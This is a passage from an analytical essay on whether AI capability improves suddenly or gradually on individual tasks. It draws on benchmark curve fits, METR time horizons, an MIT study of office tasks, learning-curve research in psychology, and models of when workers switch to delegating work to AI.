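Here S_max is the maximum score the agent approaches, t_mid is the time at which it gets halfway to that score, and β sets how steeply its score climbs. Across the five models, the curve fits with a mean R² of 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fit error falls steadily as the researchers average over more tasks, from one to all 134. When they fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted each model's average score for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point.

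Averaging many runs shrinks the sudden jumps in each one. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published gravitational-wave signal from detector data, and the judge scored five components. Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions improved its best score by a tenth of a point or more. Between the fourth and fifth hours, the agent worked out how to calibrate its model of the two orbiting bodies, and the score for that component rose from 64 to 89. Because the component carried 30% of the marks, the task score rose by about 7 points. Each model has 402 curves, from three runs on each of 134 tasks, so a jump of that size would add about 0.02 points to the average.

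An R² of 0.998 is less impressive than it sounds, because a best-so-far score can never fall, and the average of hundreds of curves that never fall is bound to be fairly smooth. Claude Opus 4.8 had 39 points by the second hour and 51 by the twelfth, so the fit probably rests mostly on the part of the S where progress slows down. The researchers also tried three other S-shaped formulas, which missed by an average of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for their own and 0.72 for a straight line in the logarithm of time. The finding that the average is smooth and S-shaped, and gets smoother with more tasks, still holds.

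Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the shape. They model a task as a network of small units of score, in which each unit the agent earns makes neighbouring units easier to earn. If x is the share already earned, the rate of progress in logarithmic time is βx(1 − x), because earlier successes help and 1 − x is the share left to earn. This gives the S-curve. A real task has a limited number of units, some of them large, so its curve rises in steps around the ideal one. Averaging over many tasks cancels these irregularities.

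However, for the average to become a single curve of this kind, the theorem requires the tasks to have nearly the same midpoint and speed, meaning that σ is close to zero. The paper states that averaging removes jaggedness but does not bring the tasks' midpoints or speeds closer together. If the midpoints are widely dispersed, the average may still be smooth and S-shaped, but its fitted midpoint and slope then describe how the tasks' midpoints are distributed.

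The paper gives a formula for how dispersion affects the average's growth when all tasks share the same β. The mean score x̄ grows at the rate β[x̄(1 − x̄) − V], where V is the variance of scores across tasks. If half the tasks are finished and half have barely started, x̄(1 − x̄) is 0.25 and V is close to 0.25, so the average barely moves until another task's score starts to rise. When every task has the same score, V is zero and the average rises as fast as the individual scores.

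Here too, the smooth curve has two possible sources, and the fits don't settle which is at work. A rival formula, the log-probit curve, is what we would expect if the agents were sweeping through tasks whose difficulties follow a log-normal distribution, which is close to the wave account. Its error was 0.398 points, against 0.390 for the formula proposed by Zhu and colleagues. They prefer their own formula because of the mechanism behind it, but acknowledge that the data can't rule out the other. In support of the mechanism, they point out that one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. That is good evidence that agents build on their earlier work, but it doesn't show whether different tasks reach their midpoints at the same time. The late breakthroughs on some tasks suggest that many don't.

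The chart's horizontal axis is the time one agent has worked on one task, and the model is the same throughout, so the curve does not describe progress from one model to the next. The paper separately reports that the gain in the first two hours of work grew about eightfold between a model from September 2025 and one from April 2026. That figure is an average over 18 tasks, so it does not show how evenly the improvement was spread across them.

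### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

In EdgeBench, single tasks and the average can at least share a formula. Averaging can also produce a shape that no single task has. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied what happens when a model may attempt a problem many times and succeeds if any attempt is right. (Schaeffer had also led the earlier paper on whether emergent abilities are a mirage.)

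If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. Each extra try reduces this chance by the same proportion, so it falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with results from the Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem. Yet the average failure rate over the 128 problems followed a power law, k^(−b), which falls far more slowly.

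The average failure rate falls slowly because the model almost never solves a small group of problems. Suppose p, the chance of solving a problem in one try, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The average failure rate after k tries is then exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. By comparison, a problem with p = 50% has a failure rate of 0.1% after ten tries. After a hundred tries, half of the remaining failures come from problems with p below 0.7%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1).

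The average is a poor guide to how many times to run a model on a particular problem. It greatly understates how much extra tries help on most problems and greatly overstates how much they help on the few that the model almost never solves.

With independent attempts, the shape of each problem's curve is known in advance, so we can infer something about the individual problems from the average. Inferring the average from the individual problems is more practical. On simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b from the distribution of single-problem success rates, and reached a given accuracy with roughly a hundred to ten thousand times less computation than by fitting a line to the average. Results on individual problems were therefore more useful for forecasting the average than its own past values. When capability rises, nobody knows the shape of the individual curves, so the average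 alone is not enough for either inference.

### Learning curves in psychology

Psychologists met this problem before AI researchers did. Group gains in speed and accuracy with practice had long seemed to follow a power law. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* proves that averaging alone can produce this law. If each learner's errors fall exponentially at a personal rate, and the rates follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family of lopsided curves), the group average is exactly a power function. The average also soon approaches a power function if the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum or follow half of a normal distribution. Although the three distributions have very different shapes, the resulting group averages differ visibly only at the start. In simulations with more than a few learners, a power function fitted the average better than an exponential did, even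 though each learner's errors fell exponentially.

The proof also applies to a single student learning many items, such as foreign words of different difficulty. This case most closely resembles a benchmark, with words in place of tasks and study time in place of capability.

*Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, traces the dispute about sudden learning in animals back to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted that an animal's behaviour could be understood only by studying it as an individual. In 1956 William Estes warned, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* summarises it, that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves, so averaged data generally can't show the form of any of them. The paper's example is a task in which people must discover a rule for sorting objects. Each person may discover it all at once, but at a different time from the others, so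 the average rises gradually as more people discover the rule.

In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam analyzed records of individual animals from several kinds of conditioning experiment. They concluded that most animals went abruptly from hardly responding to responding at nearly their final rate, and that the group curve was gradual because it averaged animals that made this change at different times.

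The psychologist Justin Harris followed their suggestion to fit a flexible curve to each animal's record, but he reached a different conclusion. He studied rats learning to approach a food dispenser. The rats often did not respond for a while, and then their response rate rose relatively gradually. A second model fitted each rat's record just as well. In that model, the strength of the learned association grows smoothly from the first trial, and the rat starts to respond once the strength passes a threshold. So an individual record may contain a late start without an abrupt change, and the late start may come from an association that was growing all along.

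The Estes argument shows that a smooth average is compatible with sudden change in individuals, but it gives no reason to think the change was sudden. Finding out requires looking at individual data, which researchers don't always do. According to *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people learn sequences by repetition, the belief that such learning is gradual rests on a pattern in data pooled over participants, which cannot establish it. Similarly, a smooth average over many AI tasks doesn't show whether performance on each task improved gradually or suddenly.

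It takes a lot of data to tell whether an individual improved smoothly or in steps. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four practice tasks on which the group curves followed the power law closely but the individual curves looked considerably different. It warns that even when an individual's record seems to contain a step, a smooth curve often fits it as well or better, and that only a very large number of observations can distinguish the two. Benchmarks usually have only one or a few attempts per task from each model, often with months between models.

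## How steep task thresholds are when measured

Benchmarks rarely repeat a task often enough to plot a success curve for that task alone, so researchers have mostly measured steepness indirectly. They order tasks by how long each takes a person, then measure how fast a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The two best-known measurements, one on software tasks and one on office work, differ in steepness by a factor of about eight.

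### METR's time horizon

For the software measurement, Kwa and colleagues at METR put together 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips takes about eight hours, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. For most tasks, METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length, but its researchers had to estimate the other 21 lengths themselves.

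Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the success rate, t is the length of the task, and h is the length at which the model passes half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. o3, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

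METR's famous chart plots the time horizon h, but the dispute over waves and tides depends on β, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer than h. A better model has a longer horizon, which shifts the whole curve of success against task length to the right. Success on tasks of a fixed length therefore rises as the horizon passes that length, and if β is large, most of the rise happens within a few doublings of the horizon.

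Measuring a task's length by how long people take is imprecise, because the result depends a good deal on whom the researchers time. In METR's own checks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a set of METR's internal code changes.

### From 50% to 80%

The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons shows how steep its threshold is. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on METR's suite. Between 80% and 50% success, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, a drop of 1.39 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Task length rises almost fourfold, or 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the slope is about −2.3 in log-odds per tenfold increase in length. Kwa and colleagues found that their models' 80% horizons were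 four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which puts the slopes between −2.3 and −1.8.

That is steep, though less so than the word "wave" suggests. For the success rate on tasks of one length to rise from 10% to 90%, the time horizon has to grow about 77-fold, or a little over six doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 3.7 years.

Ord proposes a simpler curve with only one parameter. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of fatal error for each minute of work the task would take a human. Success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. This is the same model as the chain of independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that would be 19 minutes, while METR measured 15. On this curve, success on a task rises from 10% to 90%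 over about 4.5 doublings of the horizon, or 2.6 years.

The half-life matters most to users who need near-certainty, because it implies a 99% horizon about a seventieth as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is under a minute. If horizons double every seven months, models would reach 99% on hour-long tasks nearly four years after reaching 50%.

Ord drew his curves over METR's published chart and judged that they fit roughly as well as the logistic ones, but he ran no formal comparison. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tried the same idea on 50 puzzles from Project Euler, a computational mathematics site, using 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations. They measured each puzzle's length as the geometric mean of the five fastest human solution times. Exponential decay fitted well for most of the 22 configurations with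 enough data, with a median R² of 0.92, though each fit used at most six points. They add that a Project Euler puzzle usually depends on one mathematical insight, and little can go wrong after that, so the good fit is weak evidence that errors accumulate over a chain of steps.

Their curves are steeper than METR's. For several of the weaker models, the 80% horizon was about half the 50% horizon, so the log-odds of success fell by 4.6 per tenfold increase in length. The frontier horizon on these puzzles doubled about every 75 days. At that slope, success on puzzles of a given length would rise from 10% to 90% in about eight months, which looks more like a wave than any of the other measurements here.

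### The state of METR's chart in late 2026

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed, and it said that even the enlarged suite it released in January had relatively few of them (METR, 2026). In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model with an estimate above 16 hours, a range in which METR no longer gives precise figures, according to The Decoder.

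*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November 2026. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a week of work, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Work that needs judgment lags behind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

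At 3.6 months per doubling, the 3.7-year climb would take 1.9 years if the slope has stayed the same, which is hard to tell. On METR's standard fit, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve looks shallower than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) attributes some of this to the shape of the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on easy tasks are enough to flatten the whole fit. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. METR also found that its model predicted results on unseen tasks better with one slope for all models than with a separate slope for each. Under the shared slope, Opus 4.6's two horizons are about five times apart,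 which is a slope of −1.9 per tenfold increase in task length, close to the slopes of the 2025 models.

### Office work in the MIT study

Mertens and colleagues applied the same kind of curve to a much wider range of work. They started with 18,786 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. GPT-4 selected the 11,768 tasks on which it estimated a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and GPT-5 wrote short examples of those tasks. The researchers then collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

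American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation then graded the answers, without knowing they came from AI. Each worker graded five models' answers to the same example on a scale from 1 to 9 and said how long the task would take. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. The median task takes 2.75 hours, and one in ten takes 25 hours or more.

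A grade of 7, just good enough to use as delivered, counts as a pass. For each tenfold increase in length, the log-odds of passing fall by 0.27. A model that passes 60% of one-hour tasks would pass about 53% of ten-hour tasks. If the passing grade is raised to 9, the log-odds fall by 0.21, making the curve slightly flatter still.

The slope varies by type of work. Of the 22 job families, 11 have a clearly negative slope, from −0.14 for office and administrative support to −0.39 for personal care and service. In the other 11, including legal work and healthcare, the researchers can't distinguish the slope from zero. The slope is −0.29 for computer and mathematical jobs, the family closest to METR's tasks, so the difference from METR isn't simply a difference between programmers and everyone else.

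Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. The slope was −0.27 for frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those from 2025. Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

Frontier models' success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, depending on the length of the task. On tasks of an hour and a half, they rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The gain is about 0.41 a year in log-odds, and at that pace the success rate on tasks of a given length would take almost 11 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

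The same data give a time horizon that doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's. Mertens and colleagues explain that this is misleading because, when the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in the success rate moves the point where it crosses 50% very far. They prefer to report the yearly gain in success rate, and I think they are right. Doubling times from two kinds of work can be compared only if the slopes are similar.

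If the trend in log-odds continues, Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 frontier models will pass 88% to 97% of the time on most of these tasks, depending on length. For work that matches an average worker's the range is 85% to 96%, and for better-than-average work 78% to 91%. They call this an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow. (What a forecaster can do with such a projection is a matter for a later section.)

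### How far apart the two slopes are

Mertens and colleagues compare their slope of −0.27 with a slope of −1.08 that they re-estimated from METR's data, though they also describe −1.08 as the slope that Kwa and colleagues reported. They don't say which logarithm the −1.08 slope uses or whether it pools all of METR's models. It also doesn't match the slope of −2.3 that follows from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons.

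Two explanations would fit. The −1.08 may use the natural logarithm, which would make it the fall for each 2.7-fold increase in length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope in those units is close, at −1.01, and −1.08 would equal about −2.5 per tenfold increase. Alternatively, the −1.08 may come from one curve fitted to all the models together. Their horizons ranged from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, so a pooled curve would be much flatter than any single model's, perhaps around −1 to −1.5 per tenfold increase. Under either explanation, the gap for a single model is sevenfold to ninefold, larger than the fourfold difference that Mertens and colleagues discuss.

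| Tasks | Change in log-odds per tenfold length | Success on tasks ten times longer, starting from 60% | Time for tasks of one length to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Euler puzzles, weaker models | −4.6 | 1% | 8 months |
| METR's software tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −2.3 | 13% | 3.7 years (1.9 at the latest pace) |
| MIT's office tasks, all models | −0.27 | 53% | 11 years |

The last column is for groups of equally long tasks, and a single task can climb faster than its group.

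### Explanations for the flat curve

Mertens and colleagues test several ways in which their flat curve could be an artefact.

Easy tasks at one end could make a curve look steep, and METR's suite, unlike O\*NET, contains tasks that take seconds, on which nearly every recent model succeeds. When the MIT group dropped the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only went from −1.08 to −0.99.

Pooling many models could flatten a curve, and this may have affected the −1.08 estimate. The researchers therefore fitted a separate curve to each model in their study, and with few exceptions these were no steeper than the pooled curve. With controls for the rater's background, the occupation and the model, the slope was between −0.17 and −0.25. The results also held with a different S-shaped formula and among workers who passed every attention check. The slope was −0.36 in the early waves of the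 survey, when all workers saw the models' answers in a fixed order, and −0.24 after the researchers randomised the order.

Errors in the reported lengths are a more serious possibility, because noise in a predictor always flattens its curve. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27. METR's note compared researchers' estimates of task length with later timings, and its figures imply that the typical estimate was off by a factor of about two. If the workers' reports were equally noisy, the true slope in the MIT data would be around −0.5, so noise could explain a good part of the flatness but not the whole difference. The typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to turn METR's −2.3 into −0.27.

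The researchers lean towards the explanation that the tasks themselves differ, since METR's tend to have one right outcome and office tasks often don't.

The design of the study may also have flattened the curve. Each example had to fit in about 150 words and contain everything the model needed. A person who says that a task takes 25 hours may be counting time spent finding files, calling colleagues and waiting for replies, which the models never had to do. GPT-4's screening may also have flattened the curve, if it removed the long tasks that language models were worst at. The 700-word limit on answers should make the curve steeper by hurting long tasks most, but 84% of answers were under 600 words anyway.

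### What a flat curve leaves open

Even if the flat curve is entirely real, it doesn't show that performance on individual tasks improves gradually. Suppose a task's length were unrelated to how hard it is for AI, and every task had a perfectly sharp threshold. At every length from ten minutes to ten hours, this year's model might pass 60% of the tasks every time and fail the other 40% every time, so the curve over length would be flat at 60%. If next year's model passed 70% at every length, the line would move up in parallel, as it does in the MIT data, even though one task in ten had gone from never passing to always passing and the rest had not changed.

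A flat curve shows that length predicts difficulty poorly, and this is very clear in the MIT data. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks into ten bins by length, a straight line fitted the bins' average success rates with an R² of 0.91. For single ratings, the pseudo-R², which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a predictor improves the fit, was 0.005. Whether an answer passes depends almost entirely on things other than the task's length. Some of this comes from the model and the rater's mood, but some must come from the task's difficulty, and the study doesn't separate them.

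Ord raised a related point in a footnote. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, each task could have a constant failure rate even though the aggregate doesn't show one.

Inferring steep thresholds from a steep curve is much safer than inferring gradual thresholds from a shallow one. If one model's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, tasks of any one length must have steep thresholds that lie close together, because gradual thresholds or a wide spread would have flattened the curve. METR's slope therefore limits how gradual its tasks' thresholds can typically be. The MIT slope is so shallow that it puts almost no limit on the steepness or spread of the thresholds.

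I don't think this undoes the MIT study. It looked for a wave that moves from short tasks to long ones and found little sign of one in office work. It also found that most job families improved by similar amounts, which a government planning for unemployment needs to know. But these findings are weaker evidence about what happens to individual workers. Mertens and colleagues write that individual workers are less likely to be blindsided under a rising tide, but in the invented example above, a tenth of tasks change completely in a year and the study's charts would look the same.

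The grades offer some support for the gradual reading. About 40% of answers failed, but at most 10% of all answers scored below 4, the point at which they stop being useful even as a draft. Roughly 30% scored between 4 and 6, where a worker can use the answer after editing it. So for many of these tasks, passing would save the worker some editing, but would seldom turn an unusable answer into a finished one.

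In principle, the five answers to each example hold more information. If thresholds were steep and widely spread, models of similar ability would all pass or all fail most examples. But all five answers can also pass because the worker was generous, not because the task was easy. And each model answered each example only once, so we can't tell whether a model that passed would always pass or was lucky.

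### Difficulty separated from length

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs passed it, and used human time only as a predictor of that difficulty. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian allow the relationship to curve.

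The curve relating task length to difficulty is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. The new curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a METR-style baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from six models of roughly GPT-4's era whose horizons lay between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction matters more for the chart's earlier points than for its latest ones.

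The flat stretch resembles the MIT result on a smaller scale, within METR's suite. In that stretch, a task's length is a poor predictor of whether an AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian caution that when the line is flat and task difficulties vary widely, either difficulty is hard to predict or researchers haven't found the right predictor.

They also report a number that bears more directly on single tasks. METR ran each AI on each task several times, and in 83% of cases every run gave the same result, all passes or all fails. If the runs were independent, with a success rate that depended only on the AI and the length of the task, about 60% would have been unanimous. (The 60% is as high as it is because many pairings are lopsided, such as an early model with an eight-hour task.)

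As with two attempts at each benchmark task, consistent results across repeated runs suggest that task thresholds are spread widely compared with the range of ability over which success on a single task goes from unlikely to likely. Tasks of the same length have different thresholds, and at any given time an AI is well above or well below most of them.

That is evidence for fairly steep thresholds, at least in software, but it doesn't prove that a user would see a jump. Some of the agreement between runs comes from the particular strengths of particular AIs, so two AIs of equal overall ability can each be consistent on a task and get opposite results. Nguyen and Fithian's model allows for this with a separate term. Agreement between one AI's runs also doesn't show how quickly results change across releases. A task could go from eight fails to eight passes in one release, or there could be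 a couple of models in between that pass three or five times out of eight.

### Following the same tasks across models

To settle how suddenly models improve at single tasks, someone would need to run the same tasks many times on each of a long series of models, a few months apart at most. The tasks would have to stay private so developers couldn't train on them, and the results should include graded scores as well as passes and fails. Nobody seems to have done this for office work. The MIT data come from a single survey in which each model answered a different selection of examples once.

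METR's results, which cover 228 software tasks and 26 AIs with usually eight runs of each pairing, come closest to showing how steep individual task thresholds are. But the published analyses don't estimate steepness separately for each task. Nguyen and Fithian assume that every task has the same steepness, and METR's March note lists a separate steepness for each task among the changes METR did not have room to try.

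The same note does contain a small part of the right comparison. To check whether publicly available tasks had inflated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, METR listed the six public tasks on which the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had not succeeded on every attempt.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
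| Inference on coding-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| A small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Fixing an embedding | 50% | 100% |
| A research question on which option does worse | 0% | 0% |

Pass rates on five of the six tasks rose by at least 50 points from one model to the next, and two went from no passes to nearly all passes. A model that fails all eight attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 30%, and one that passes all eight could have a true rate as low as 70%. So even on a cautious reading, the success rate on the first task in the table rose by about 40 points in one release.

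This list is a poor basis for generalising, because it leaves out every private task and every public task that Opus 4.5 already passed on each attempt. Four of the five tasks that improved belong to RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning problems in which the agent tries to get the highest score it can. METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at that kind of work, so the four improvements may reflect a single new strength. They were enough to move the headline figure, since without the public tasks Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7.

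RE-Bench gives a continuous score, which METR counts as a pass if it reaches the average that human experts achieved in about eight hours. A model could approach that average gradually for a year and then reach it on every attempt. The underlying scores would show whether Opus 4.5 had been just short of the human average or far below it.

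## When gradual improvement changes how a job is done

If the MIT group is right that AI's success rate on most office tasks rises by several percentage points a year, a worker may still change how she works from one month to the next. This is because she has only a few ways of doing a job, and the fastest one changes when the AI's success rate passes a certain level.

### The break-even rate

A worker can do a task by hand in *m* minutes or give it to AI. Each AI attempt takes *a* minutes of her time to write the request and check the result, and she tries again until an attempt passes. If each attempt passes independently with probability *q*, she needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so using AI takes an average of *a*/*q* minutes. This is faster than working by hand when *q* is above *a*/*m*. If each attempt takes 10 minutes of her time and the task takes 40 minutes by hand, AI saves time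 once *q* is above 25%.

A worker who tries once and does the task by hand after a failure has the same break-even rate as one who keeps retrying. She spends a + (1 − q)m minutes on average, which is also below m when q is above a/m. Giving up early saves her less time, but it protects her when attempts aren't independent. A model that fails on a bad scan will probably fail on it again, and someone who kept retrying might never finish.

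Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work from 44 occupations, where a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. In their main scenario, the expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, asks again if it isn't good enough, and does the work herself if the drafts keep failing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from their figures that review time would limit the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times even if every draft passed, which puts the break-even pass rate at about 28%. *GDPval* estimated a speed-up of 1.12 times with a single attempt and 1.39 times with repeated attempts, far below the "roughly 100x faster" in OpenAI's announcement. Both estimates are consistent with drafts passing about 39% of the time.

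OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly on GDPval. An expert with a break-even rate of 28% would have had no reason to use them until they reached that rate, and a growing reason as they improved beyond it.

### A job with two steps

Suppose closing the month's books has two steps, matching the bank statement and writing a report from the matched entries. Each step takes the bookkeeper 40 minutes by hand, or 10 minutes to request from an AI and check. The AI gets each step right with probability q.

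The job takes her 80 minutes by hand. If she gives the AI both steps and checks each one, it takes 20/q minutes. She can also let the AI do both steps in one go and check only the report. Each attempt takes her 10 minutes but passes only if both steps are right, which has probability q², so the job takes 10/q² minutes.

| Success rate per step | By hand (minutes) | Checking each step | Checking only the report |
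|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 100 | 250 |
| 25% | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 40% | 80 | 50 | 63 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 80 | 33 | 28 |
| 80% | 80 | 25 | 16 |

Below 25%, she is best off working by hand. Between 25% and 50%, she should check each step, and above 50% she should check only the report. At 25%, she stops matching entries and writing reports herself and instead checks about eight attempts, which takes 80 minutes, the same as working by hand. At 50%, she stops checking the matched entries, and the job takes 40 minutes whether or not she checks them.

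The way she works changes suddenly at each switch, but the time the job takes falls continuously. At 26% reliability, one point past the break-even rate, she has gone from giving AI none of the job to giving it all of it, yet she saves only about three minutes in 80. The benefit of further progress does jump at 50%, where the time saved by each additional point of reliability doubles from 0.8 minutes to 1.6.

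A longer job has more switches, and the later ones are smaller. With many identical steps, it is best to check after every two steps once the success rate per step, q, reaches 50%, every three at 67%, every ten at 90% and every hundred at 99%. (A run of k + 1 steps beats a run of k once q passes k/(k + 1).) Going from nine steps per check to ten barely changes how the job is done, so the abrupt changes should mostly come early, or in jobs with few steps.

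### Errors that nobody catches

The 25% figure assumes that the bookkeeper spots every bad output. Suppose her check misses one in ten, and each error she misses takes ten hours to fix. The break-even rate on a single 40-minute task then rises from 25% to 69%. If she doesn't check at all, and the request takes no time, she expects to lose 600(1 − q) minutes per task to errors, so handing it over saves time only above 93%. If errors take a hundred hours to fix, the break-even rate is 95% with checking and 99.3% without. Without checking, the break-even rate is 1 − m/c, where c is the number of minutes an error takes to fix, so it approaches 100% as errors take longer to fix.

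These figures treat manual work as flawless, which biases the comparison against the AI. Lijo compares the errors in finished work done with and without AI, and divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error does less harm than losing 600 minutes. Two users who get identical results from the same model can therefore be right to make opposite decisions about using it.

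Lijo also lets the worker decide how long to check, and assumes that her chance of overlooking an error falls exponentially with the time she spends looking. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if she misses it, checking no longer saves time once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain one. Above that rate, each tenfold drop in the model's error rate cuts checking by about 11.5 minutes but still leaves errors in 0.85% of finished work. As the model improves, her checking time shrinks gradually to zero.

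In Lijo's experiment, however, an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs against company filings switched abruptly between checking and not checking, near the error rate at which the costs in its instructions made the two equally good. When Lijo told it that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This was one AI model given explicit costs, so it is weak evidence about people. But it does show that a gradual change in reliability can abruptly change a reviewer's behaviour, even when the reviewer could adjust gradually.

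### The chaining model

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-step job to a model of a whole workflow. In the October 2026 version, AI capability is represented by a quality α between 0 and 1, and AI succeeds at a step of difficulty d with probability α^d. At α = 0.9, it succeeds 90% of the time on a step of difficulty 1 and 31% of the time on a step of difficulty 11.

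A firm can have a person do a step by hand, have AI do it and a person check it, or make it part of a chain. In a chain, AI does consecutive steps without interruption and a person checks only the final output. If the check fails, the whole chain starts again, so its expected time is the time to check the last step divided by the product of all the steps' success probabilities. The firm chooses the arrangement with the lowest total time.

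Their main example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the last, for a total of 35.4 units. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 15.6. Only 26% of attempts at the chain pass, but each failure uses only the 4 units needed to check the last step. Most of the saving comes from not checking the first step, which AI nearly always gets right but which takes as long to check as to do.

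The example depends on a short look at the last output revealing mistakes made two steps earlier. If that look took more than about 9 units instead of 4, the chain would be slower than the step-by-step arrangement. Demirer and colleagues point out that checking could take longer for longer chains, and that chaining would still help if the extra time were less than the added step would otherwise take. A quick final check is plausible for a bank reconciliation, which either balances or doesn't, but much less plausible for a legal opinion based on a misread contract.

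AI can take over a step without getting any better at it, because one check can cover several steps. Suppose AI still succeeds on the middle step 30% of the time, and on the first step 35% of the time. It is then cheapest for a person to do both steps. If AI's success rate on the first step rises to 40%, it becomes cheaper to have AI do both in a row and check the result once. A worker who did only the middle step and tracked AI's performance on it would see no change before losing the work.

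Demirer and colleagues use a two-step example to show what happens as AI quality, α, rises. The hard step has difficulty 11 and the easy one difficulty 1, with the same times as the middle and last steps above. Below α = 0.5, a person does both steps, in 14 units of time. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Above that, the firm chains the two steps. Total time falls only from 14 to 10.3 as α rises to about 0.92, then falls to 4 as α rises to 1. At the switch to chaining, the gain from a small improvement in α jumps about thirtyfold.

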